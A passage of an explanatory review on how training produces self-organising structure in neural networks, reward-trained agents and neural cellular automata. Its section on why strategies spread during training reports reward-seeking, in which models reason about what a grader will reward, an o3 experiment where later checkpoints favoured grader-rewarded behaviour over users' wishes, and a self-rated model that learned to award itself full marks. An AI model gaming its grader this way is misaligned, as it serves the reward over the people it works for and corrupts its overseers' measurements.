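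Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning matters. The images from which the skull evolved were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry, while gradient descent trained the network on the finished picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers evolved networks to match a fixed picture, and the resulting networks were unnecessarily large. This suggests that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent itself.

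But Picbreeder also relied on an outside signal, because people chose which pictures to breed. The comparison is between a fixed target and human choices that changed along the way, so it doesn't show that networks become more orderly without outside guidance. It also covers only three pictures in detail. Kumar and colleagues discuss signs of fracture in language models but leave open how fractured those models are.

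*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, one of several 2026 papers that followed up on these results, replaced Picbreeder's human users with models that process both images and text. In the network behind one of the resulting skulls, most changes to a single weight still left something like a skull. This network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no separate controls for the eyes and mouth. Selecting images without a fixed target therefore seems to help even when models do the selecting, though less than in the original Picbreeder.

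Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. They changed each weight slightly, asked an AI model whether the resulting picture still showed the same object, and scored the network by the share of weights for which it did. Their method for removing redundant units finds two units in a layer that respond in nearly the same way, deletes one at random, retrains the network and repeats. In one case, this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left internal pictures that were clearly more symmetrical.

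Three standard methods that kept as many weights as the new method scored zero on the skull, a butterfly and an apple, while the new method always scored above zero. The choice of which connections to keep therefore matters more than the number kept. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and scores fell quickly with fewer or more. The scores depend on an AI model's judgement, although Do and colleagues report that the scores agree with what the internal pictures show.

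Two of Kumar's co-authors later tested adding a second objective in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). They trained a helper network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and trained the main network both to do its task and to make its activity easy for the helper to reconstruct. This rewards regularity, because regular patterns are easier to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular internal pictures than one trained only to draw it.

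They also tested the method on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Transformers trained on such problems often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, and researchers call the late improvement grokking. In one run without the helper, a transformer got at least 99% of its training examples right in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to do the same on new problems. The fastest version with a helper typically needed about a twelfth as many steps, not counting the work of training the helper.

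Sheppard and colleagues' method is close to Vieira and Gabora's idea of training for internal coherence, because part of the training signal depends on the network's own activity. But the designers chose to reward regularity, and the helper is needed only during training. Their results suggest that an outside objective can produce a well-organised network if it covers the network's internal activity as well as its output.

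### Circuits that compete and share parts

Structure inside a network can also disappear during training. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied transformers that developed in-context learning and later lost it. If a prompt contains several labelled drawings and one to be labelled, a network could find the matching drawing in the prompt and copy its label, or it could store the label in its weights during training and use the prompt only to narrow down the options. Copying developed faster, but the strategy that relied on the weights eventually replaced it.

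The researchers call this "coopetition" because the strategies compete but also help each other by sharing some of their parts. Adding a branch to the two-weight network shows how this can happen. The output becomes *w*(*p* + *q*)*x*, where the two routes, *p* and *q*, share the weight *w*. As *p* grows, it makes *w* grow faster, which can speed up *q*. But *p* also reduces the error, and *q* stops growing once no error is left.

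Singh and colleagues developed a mathematical model of this process and used it to find a way to preserve in-context learning. They changed the data so that the drawing in the question exactly matched one in the prompt. The network kept copying from the prompt because training no longer favoured the competing strategy, and the circuit played no part in preserving itself.

### Layers that correct or replace one another

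Some networks keep working when researchers remove one of their parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off single attention layers in language models and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off units at random during training and so teaches some networks to cope with missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the same kind of compensation in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

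*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in undamaged models. Each layer of a transformer adds numbers to the list that represents a token. The researchers compared these additions using a measure that is 1 if two additions point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. In five of the seven model families tested, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer cancelled part of what the previous layer had added. Additions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

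The models learned to do this during training. One with 7 billion weights showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21% and kept getting stronger. It was absent in the GPT-2 and Phi families, so accurate prediction doesn't require it.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer was responding to another by changing the size of a layer's addition before passing it on. The next layer opposed larger additions more strongly and smaller ones more weakly. When they removed the addition completely, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the removed addition. The correction was also selective, cancelling some parts of the addition and strengthening others. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

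This is some of the clearest evidence that training to predict makes a network's parts constrain one another, because the researchers changed one part and measured the effect on another. Information only passes forwards while the model processes a token, so the two layers influence each other only during training, when the weights of both change to reduce the same loss.

Compensation also makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove parts of a network. Suppose one layer normally adds 5 to the score of the correct word, and a later layer adds an extra 3 when the first is missing. Removing the first layer lowers the score by only 2, which makes that layer look less important than it is. Removal can also put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, as Patrawala and colleagues warn about their own most extreme tests.

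Researchers often call this kind of compensation "self-repair", but the network does not restore the missing layer, and the remaining layers compensate again for every new token.

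## Theory and experiments on agents trained for reward

The networks in the previous section only had to predict. An agent trained for reward also has to act, and its actions change what it observes next. In *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that such training could account for intelligence as a whole.

### The claim that reward is enough

Silver and colleagues illustrate the idea with a squirrel that tries to eat as much as it can. It has to recognise nuts, climb to them, crack them open and remember where it buried the rest. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for memory, because it goes hungry if it forgets where its nuts are. The same reasoning suggests that reward should make abilities fit together, since remembering where a nut is doesn't help a squirrel that can't dig it up.

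This is partly a claim about how to explain existing abilities. Silver and colleagues also conjecture, more boldly, that a good enough learner in a rich enough environment could reach general intelligence by trial and error. They don't guarantee how much experience that would take.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single numerical reward is not enough for all this. For example, a kitchen robot should wash plates quickly but also avoid breaking them. With a single reward, its designers have to decide in advance how many clean plates make up for a broken one. Vamplew and colleagues therefore prefer agents that keep a separate score for each aim.

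In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether maximising a reward can capture every goal. They also object to treating learning as finding a solution to a task rather than as adaptation. The second objection matters more for self-maintenance, because an agent that has found the best policy for a fixed task has nothing left to learn, whereas an organism's circumstances keep changing, so it has to stay able to learn.

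Gershman doubts that one ultimate objective can explain all intelligence. Natural selection may have produced every intelligent animal by favouring those that reproduced, but this explains little about how intelligence works.

An agent can also collect reward without having these abilities. *Physics of RL*, an essay about how reward training shapes AI models, notes that in the extreme case a model could memorise a table of good actions for every environment it trains in. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on what counts as a rich enough environment, which would have to be too varied for memorising to work.

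### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents that are good at a wide enough range of tasks must have an internal model of the world. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need such a model because an agent can always look at the world itself.

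The analysis assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between such sequences. Its success rate can fall short of the best possible agent's by at most a fraction δ, called the failure rate. For example, if the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to reach it at least 72% of the time.

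Given these assumptions, an investigator can work out the environment's probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. The investigator offers the agent two ways to succeed over 100 pushes: the door opens more than *k* times, or it opens at most *k* times. The agent must commit to one with its first move. A capable agent bets on more than *k* when *k* is 50 and on at most *k* when *k* is 90. It switches when *k* is about 70, so the investigator concludes that the door opens about 70% of the time.

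An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. For an event with probability *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.75 for goals with two steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that can handle long tasks must therefore have learned accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. But it may know almost nothing about rare events. If *p* is 0.01, the possible error at 101 steps is about 0.015, larger than *p* itself.

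The result doesn't hold for agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy that puts no limits on the individual probabilities. For example, an agent might always choose the left door whether the left and right doors open 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with more data could manage longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

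### Why a recoverable model is not a self-maintaining part

The theorem partly supports Silver and colleagues. If reward training produces an agent that is good at many long tasks, that agent will contain information about how its world works, whether or not a designer intended it. But the theorem applies to any competent agent, however it learned, so it doesn't show that reward training will produce such an agent.

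The theorem also doesn't show that the model is a separate part of the agent. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table that listed the right move for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem. An investigator could work out from the table how often the door opens, but no entry affects any other, and if part of the table were erased, the rest would not restore it.

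An older version of this idea is the good regulator theorem, which Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970. It is often summarised as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues think it proves much less. Under its assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same situation in the same way, but a regulator that takes the same action in every situation could also meet that condition. Their own theorem proves more because it links having a model to success at many different goals.

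Researchers disagree about world models partly because they use the term differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that researchers can view even a policy as containing an implicit model. Readers can therefore easily mistake a result about information in a policy for one about mechanisms inside the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, but researchers need experiments to find out whether an agent uses its model.

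### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent was "model-free", meaning that it had no built-in component for predicting what its actions would do. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

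The agent's network has three recurrent layers, and it updates its internal activity three times before each move. After 250 million moves of training for reward, the researchers looked for signs of a plan. They trained simple probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so they were using information that the network had computed.

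The estimates for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, its plans became more accurate during the 15 extra updates this gave it.

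As in the experiments with planets, a probe might find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers tried to change the plan. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. The agent normally takes the shorter route. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never use, and the first step of the long route as part of the plan. For comparison, they also made random changes of a similar size. The table gives the share of puzzles that the agent then solved by the longer route.

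| Layer changed | Walking, planned change | Walking, random change | Pushing, planned change | Pushing, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random changes varied widely between sets, but the planned changes worked much more often on average in every case. The agent's plan also developed alongside its ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Among copies of the agent from the first 50 million moves of training, those with clearer plans gained more from standing still.

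This is good evidence of mutual constraint. The researchers changed only the squares on the short route and the start of the long one, and in the examples they show, the agent filled in the rest of the long route. It is also self-organisation, since nobody told the agent to represent routes or to search from both ends. However, the network's design helped, because each layer has the same eight-by-eight layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

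The experiment doesn't show whether a plan can restore itself after being altered, because the researchers repeated the change to the short route at every move and the agent never had a chance to return to its original plan. They could test this by making the change once and then leaving the network alone, although an agent that recovered its plan might just be working it out again from the board.

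### Why some strategies spread during training

Reward training seems to build complex behaviour in stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that agents will move from simple policies that do badly to complex ones that do well. Its measure of complexity is, roughly, higher when more of the weights have to take precise values. In a small grid world, the agent's shortfall in reward dropped in sudden steps, and complexity jumped at the same moments. Deep linear networks similarly learn one pattern after another, so this kind of order isn't specific to prediction.

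Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several AI organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A trait is any recurring feature of how a model behaves or reasons, such as thinking about what the grader will reward.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes one such trait more likely to emerge. The trait is reward-seeking, a habit of thinking about how to get reward, and the essay uses a simple mathematical model to show how it could spread. Suppose that a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts at a task, and these attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, while the others earn 0.5. In a standard equation for selection, the share of attempts with the trait grows at the rate

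share × (1 − share) × advantage = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009

Now suppose there are ten similar tasks, and growth in each adds a fifth as much growth to each of the others. The rate in every task becomes 0.009 × (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 0.025, nearly three times as high.

The model also gets better at each task without thinking about the grader. If this closes the gap in reward with reward-seeking early enough, reward-seeking stops spreading. Tricks that suit one task may be of little use in another, so adding tasks helps reward-seeking, a general strategy, more than it helps the tricks. In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be before it took over.

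These simulations assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as direct skill. They also assume that improving at one doesn't improve the other, which is probably unrealistic, according to the essay. Readers objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning each skill. One also noted that arithmetic transfers well but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might therefore favour useful general abilities instead of reward-seeking.

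Evidence from language models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reward training and taught each one that its grader would reward one behaviour while another authority, such as its users, wanted a different one. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect.

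Whichever traits spread, they do so because the training program reinforces attempts that earn more reward. The traits don't sustain themselves. If the designer changed the reward so that a trait no longer helped to earn it, the same program would start to remove that trait.

### Rewards that come from the agent's own body

In the examples so far, the reward came from a game or a grader. It can also depend on the agent's own condition, as hunger depends on an animal's. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed such a reward in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Homeostasis is how a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point.

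Let D be the distance between the current level and the set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which that distance falls:

reward = D before − D after

If the set point for energy is 100 and a meal raises the level from 80 to 90, the distance falls from 20 to 10 and the reward is 10. If the agent then eats until the level reaches 115, the distance rises from 10 to 15 and the reward is −5. Food therefore brings more reward when the agent is hungry, and overeating reduces its total reward.

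When we add up these rewards over time with a discount factor γ, most of the terms combine, and the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the distance at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later distances. The agent can't change D₀, so the way to get the most reward is to keep the later distances small. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes from 80 to 90 and stays there earns 10 in total. One that falls back to 80 on the next step and stays there earns only 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. An agent that starved itself so that it could enjoy eating again would also earn less than one that stayed at 90.

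This brings reward close to the free energy principle. If the agent's energy followed a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, its surprisal would be 1.5 lower at 90 than at 80. If D were the squared distance, the reward would be proportional to this fall in surprisal. But the bell curve would describe what the designer wanted, while the free energy principle starts from how the system actually behaves.

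Naoto Yoshida and colleagues applied this approach to larger problems in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024). They trained deep networks to control simulated bodies and compared several rewards based on homeostasis. Rewarding the agent for reducing the distance between its internal state and its target worked best. The trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state, without separate instructions for when to seek each resource.

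Unlike a thermostat, these agents learn which actions bring a level back to normal. But the level is still a number in a simulation. The simulated body doesn't wear out, and eating restores the level by a rule the designer wrote.

### What agents with limited energy represent

A need of this kind might also change an agent's internal organisation. Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, looked for signs of this. Allostasis means preparing for a need before it arises, such as by eating before a long walk, whereas homeostasis corrects a shortage that already exists.

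The agents had 40 steps to eat three pieces of food in a seven-by-seven grid that also contained three threats. An episode ended early if they ran out of energy. They received noisy directions to the nearest food and the nearest threat, along with their energy level, the time and a signal when they were standing on food. In several versions of the task, Hayes delayed or removed some of these inputs. Some agents used ordinary recurrent networks, and others used spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do.

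The trained agents did better than random behaviour and a set of handwritten rules, and a recurrent network with an added memory of recent events did best. Hayes then tried to predict from activity early in an episode whether the agent would eat everything safely and efficiently. The best score was 0.802, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a randomly chosen successful episode would get a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 80% of the time.

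After Hayes removed the direct measurements of energy, a probe could still detect when an agent was low on energy. Disrupting the network's memory, senses or energy-related mechanisms changed its behaviour, the predictions made from its activity, or both. Information about particular future events, such as meeting a threat, was weaker.

Hayes's results partly support the idea that limited energy leads to organised internal states. The states carry information about later events, and at least some of the mechanisms behind them affect what the agent does. But the agent receives its energy level as an input at every step, so it isn't surprising that its activity reflects that level. Hayes also designed some of the spiking networks' energy-sensitive parts by hand and describes the energy variable as an engineered constraint, not a model of metabolism.

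### Curiosity and empowerment

Some rewards depend on what an agent learns or can do, without reference to a body. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it entirely from its own observations. Belikov reviews several such rewards and asks whether they could lead artificial networks to specialise and organise themselves without a shared external objective.

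Curiosity usually means a reward for prediction error, so the agent seeks out what it can't yet predict. The standard problem is a television showing random static, which never becomes predictable, so the agent can keep earning reward by watching it forever. Rewarding learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error, avoids this because the agent never gets better at predicting static. But this reward runs out once the agent has learned everything within reach.

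Empowerment rewards an agent for having control over what happens next. It measures how much an action tells us about the next state:

I = H(next state) − H(next state, given the action)

Here H is entropy, which is higher when the outcome is harder to guess, and both terms are calculated for the agent's current state. In Belikov's example, an agent in the centre of a grid can move in four directions. If it picks each one equally often, the four possible next squares are equally likely, so the first term is 2 bits. Knowing the action removes all the uncertainty, so the second term is 0 and the difference is 2 bits. If the floor were so slippery that the agent always slid in a random direction, the second term would also be 2 bits and the difference would be 0. The agent would therefore have no incentive to seek out random static, because its actions don't affect the picture.

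In practice, an agent can estimate this by learning to guess which action it took, given the states before and after. If it would have chosen a move with probability 0.25 and can identify the move with certainty afterwards, its reward is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. If it still gives the move a probability of 0.25 afterwards, the reward is 0. To maximise this reward, the agent therefore also has to reduce a prediction error.

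An agent that maximises empowerment can still do very little. Belikov notes that it may stay in a small area where it can switch between many states. For example, an agent in an open room might never enter a corridor that leads somewhere interesting, because the corridor offers fewer options at each step.

Belikov thinks more capable agents may need several rewards that make up for one another's weaknesses, along with memory, communication and pressure from the environment. One proposed experiment would limit an agent's resources, so that a comfortable routine eventually becomes unsustainable and the agent has to explore. Another would connect many recurrent agents, each with its own intrinsic reward, to see whether they take on different roles as cells do in a body. Both experiments are still plans, so they don't yet show that agents organise themselves in these ways.

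### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman's agent also goes looking for surprises, but only pleasant ones. The attraction of a goal is the expected discounted sum of the reward prediction errors that the agent will meet while pursuing it. Each error contains the agent's estimate of the next state's value, and the following error subtracts the same estimate again. Almost everything cancels, leaving

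attraction = actual value − estimated value

If pursuing a goal is actually worth 10 and the agent thinks it is worth 6, the goal's attraction is 4. Once the agent has learned the true value, the attraction is 0 and the agent moves on. The formula requires the estimate to stay almost fixed while the agent adds up the errors. The agent can't apply the formula directly because it doesn't know the true value, so it has to learn to predict which goals will turn out better than expected.

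An agent that chooses its own goals might cheat by rating every state as highly rewarding. Gershman's formula discourages this, because an agent that already expects every state to be rewarding can't be pleasantly surprised. To stop the agent from ignoring things it already knows are good, Gershman also suggests combining this formula with ordinary reward.

Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, describes an informal experiment in which a language model with two billion weights rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and received the rating as its reward. Training compared 16 answers to the same question and reinforced those with above-average ratings. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 questions in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one took on the persona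 of a loyal party member, and another learned to say that its own answer deserved full marks.

The model's ratings changed its weights, and its weights determined its later ratings, so small random differences early on could grow. The resulting personalities were largely consistent across questions, and nobody designed them. But this loop includes only the weights and the ratings, and neither produces the training program that turns a rating into a change of weights.

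### Whether these objectives are still outside

All of these rewards use a signal from inside the agent, but a designer still decided how to produce it.

| Reward | Where the signal comes from | What the designer chose |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic | The agent's simulated body | The variables and their set points |
| Curiosity | The agent's prediction errors | What to predict and how to measure the error |
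| Empowerment | The effect of actions on later states | The available actions and the formula |
| Gershman's subjective function | The gap between actual and estimated value | The rule for choosing goals |
| Zhong's self-rating | The model's opinion of its answer | The question, the scale and the training method |

Gershman acknowledges that a modeller can describe an agent that chooses its goals as an ordinary agent with a fixed reward, just as they can treat hunger as part of the environment, but defends the original description on practical grounds. An agent that has settled on a goal can ignore everything else and solve a smaller problem, though it may stick with a bad goal for too long.

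A designer's involvement can't be decisive, since animals didn't choose their set points either. Animals and agents differ in what happens when the set point is wrong. A person whose body aimed for 20°C instead of 37°C would die. If an engineer changes an agent's energy set point from 100 to 10, the agent learns to keep its energy near 10 and the computer runs exactly as before. Even if the agent runs out of energy and the episode ends, the program can start another episode with the same network.

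This is why a better formula would not satisfy theorists who think organisms have needs of their own. They would require the agent to regulate something it actually depends on. Even a robot vacuum cleaner comes closer when it recharges its battery, although its owner still has to replace its worn parts.

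## Self-repairing simulations and living neuron cultures

The agents trained for reward never had to maintain their own bodies, but some simulated patterns do. These patterns were trained to do so by gradient descent towards a goal that a person chose, and they are the clearest evidence that an outside objective can produce self-maintenance.

### Growing a picture from one cell

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells. At each step, a rule updates every cell based on its own state and its neighbours' states. People usually write this rule by hand, but *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) used a small neural network instead and trained it to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell.

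Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, and a fourth, called alpha, gives its opacity. A cell counts as alive if its own alpha or that of one of its eight neighbours is above 0.1, and the program resets all other cells to zero. The remaining 12 numbers have no set meaning, so training can turn them into signals that pass between cells.

At each step, a cell receives 48 inputs. These are its own 16 numbers and, for each number, a horizontal and a vertical slope, which measure how that number changes across the neighbouring cells from left to right and from top to bottom. For example, if alpha is 0 in the three cells on the left and 1 in the three on the right, the horizontal slope is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, because the middle row counts double. The network turns the 48 inputs into 16 changes, which the program adds to the cell's state. Every cell uses the same network, which has about 8,000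 weights. Each cell has a 50% chance of skipping its update at each step, so the cells don't need a shared clock.

A training run starts with one living cell and applies the rule for 64 to 96 steps. The program then compares the colours and alpha with the target picture. The loss is a squared error, as in forecasting, although the network produces a picture rather than predicting an observation. Gradient descent adjusts each weight using the error traced back through all the steps.

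The cells never receive their position or a view of the whole grid, so the lizard's shape has to come from interactions between neighbours. The picture forms by self-organisation, although the designer chose what it would show.

### Why the first patterns didn't last

The first rules grew the right picture, but when the simulation ran for longer than it had in training, many of the pictures died out or kept growing. The loss measured the picture only at the end of each training run, so training did not discourage this.

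A single number can show the problem. Suppose it starts at 0 and should be 1 after 80 steps. Three different rules achieve this:

| Rule | After 80 steps | After 160 steps | 80 steps after someone changes a finished 1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.0125 at every step | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Add 0.0125 for 80 steps, then stop | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

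Only the third rule makes 1 an attractor, but checking the number only at step 80 during training can't distinguish between these rules. To rule out the first, some runs have to start from a finished 1, with a check that the number stays there. To rule out the second, some runs have to start from a damaged value.

Mordvintsev and colleagues made both changes. They kept a pool of 1,024 grids, each starting as a single living cell. At each training step, they drew a few grids from the pool, ran the rule on them and put the results back, so later steps often started from complete pictures. They reset one grid in each batch to a single cell so that the network would keep its ability to grow the picture from the start. To teach repair, they also erased random circles from some of the best pictures before running the rule. The resulting patterns could regrow even after types of damage absent from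 training, such as missing rectangles.

Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026) compared the three kinds of training under matched conditions in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* They trained ten networks with each kind to draw a flower or a heart. All 30 drew their picture accurately at step 96, but they behaved very differently afterwards.

| Training | Still showed the picture at step 4,096 | Average repair of damage, flower | Average repair of damage, heart |
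|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 2 of 10 | −46% | −46% |
| Growth and persistence | 10 of 10 | −7% | 4% |
| Growth, persistence and damage | 10 of 10 | 85% | 99% |

The repair figures are the share of damage-induced error that disappeared within 80 steps, so a negative figure means the damage got worse. The networks trained for persistence could keep a picture for thousands of steps but hardly repaired it. Persistence and repair are therefore separate abilities, and a network with a low loss on the original task did not necessarily have either.

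Simulated structures can sometimes repair themselves without being trained to repair damage. One of Mordvintsev and colleagues' lizards regrew well although it was trained only to persist. In *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues found that this ability depends on the shape. Without damage training, a simulated tree regrew after they cut it in half, but a caterpillar-like machine regrew 30% of its blocks, compared with 99% after damage training.

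Zuo and colleagues also tested whether randomly skipping updates keeps the patterns stable. With skipping, all ten networks trained for persistence learned to draw their picture, compared with three of ten without it. But the ten networks trained with skipping also kept their pictures for 4,096 steps when every cell updated at every step, so skipping made the rule easier to learn but was not needed to keep the pictures stable afterwards. The learning advantage also depended on the settings, since four attempts without skipping succeeded at lower learning rates.

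### What the repair restores

A picture that looks the same after repair may have a different internal state. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (Kvalsund and Stovold, 2026) examined three networks that drew a gecko. In all three, the picture looked still while the network's internal values kept changing, although researchers had often assumed that such patterns settle into a fixed state. One network repeated a single cycle, and the other two seemed to combine several rhythms that never quite line up.

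The networks they examined returned to their original cycles after slight disturbances. When a large circle was erased, the gecko always grew back, but the network's state sometimes settled into a new cycle. In one network, the average state in the new cycle was 0.6 away from the original, compared with 0.0009 when the network returned to its old cycle. The loss covers only the visible picture, so the networks were not trained to restore the hidden activity. If we count that activity as part of the pattern's organisation, these repairs were incomplete.

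Repair also involves much more of the pattern than the damaged area. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026), Masumori, Sato and Ikegami studied eight networks that each maintained a lizard-shaped pattern of about 500 living cells. They erased a circle with a radius of five cells, then blocked small updates, but not large ones, beyond a certain distance from the damage. Repair was significantly worse unless all cells within 14 cells of the damage could make small updates freely. That area contained about 74% of the lizard.

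This is strong evidence of mutual constraint, because changing what distant cells could do affected the repair. Masumori and colleagues suggest that constant small fluctuations help the cells coordinate. But the experiment blocked every small update, including any that were correcting errors, so it can't separate the effects of fluctuations and small corrections.

In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) added attention and long-range links between cells to these systems. The new networks learned faster and tolerated damage better than networks whose cells exchanged information only with their neighbours.

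### The parts that the pattern can't repair

Erasing part of the lizard doesn't damage the rule, because the weights are stored outside the grid and every surviving cell still uses the complete network. If someone changed the weights, the lizard couldn't restore them. The pattern depends on a rule and a computer that don't depend on it, so the whole system does not have closure of constraints.

The case is less clear inside the simulated world. A cell stays alive only if it or a neighbour has enough alpha, so the cells help keep one another alive. But as with other simulated cells, the case depends on whether the computer counts as part of the system.

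Mordvintsev and colleagues imagine a physical version built as a grid of tiny computers, each with about 10 kilobytes of memory for the rule and 256 bytes for its state. The grid could recover its picture after some of the computers failed and restarted. But a computer with a broken chip would stay broken, because its neighbours could send it only numbers.

In *Petri Dish NCA*, Zhang, Risi and Darlow removed one of these limits by letting the rules change during the simulation. Up to 15 networks compete for space on one grid, and gradient descent keeps training each of them to spread. A network's loss is −ln *A*, where *A* is its total presence on the grid. Raising *A* from 100 to 200 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 10,000 to 10,100 lowers the loss by only 0.01.

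Each network produces "attack" and "defence" numbers for a cell, and the better its attack matches its rivals' defences, the more it controls what happens there. In some runs, pairs of networks gained and lost territory together, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as early signs of cooperation. A follow-up, *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), has a background environment that constantly makes random changes to the cells, so a network has to keep defending its territory to survive.

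This is closer to an organism than the lizard is, because the objective is the network's own presence rather than a picture. But the objective and the training program still come from outside the network.

### Moving patterns that survive collisions

A target picture also fixes what the finished pattern looks like. Researchers can leave this open by working in Lenia, a smooth version of the classic cellular automaton Game of Life. Each cell has a value from 0 to 1. At every step, the rule raises or lowers that value based on a weighted average of the cell's surroundings. For instance, a rule might raise the value when this average is near 0.2 and reduce it when the average is far from 0.2.

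Some Lenia rules produce compact patterns that glide across the grid. Each pattern moves by growing new cells at the front while the ones at the back die, so it keeps its shape while its cells are replaced. Earlier gliders were rare, and people found them mostly by hand. They also tended to break apart when they hit something.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) automated the search in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*. Their program adjusted the 132 numbers that define the rule and the pattern's starting shape. It worked in a loop:

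1. Choose a target position, usually a little further away than earlier patterns had reached.
2. Find the earlier rule that came closest to that position.
3. Adjust this rule by gradient descent, often after a random change, so that after 50 steps the grid looks more like a disc at the target.
4. Test the new rule with 20 random arrangements of obstacles and save the result.

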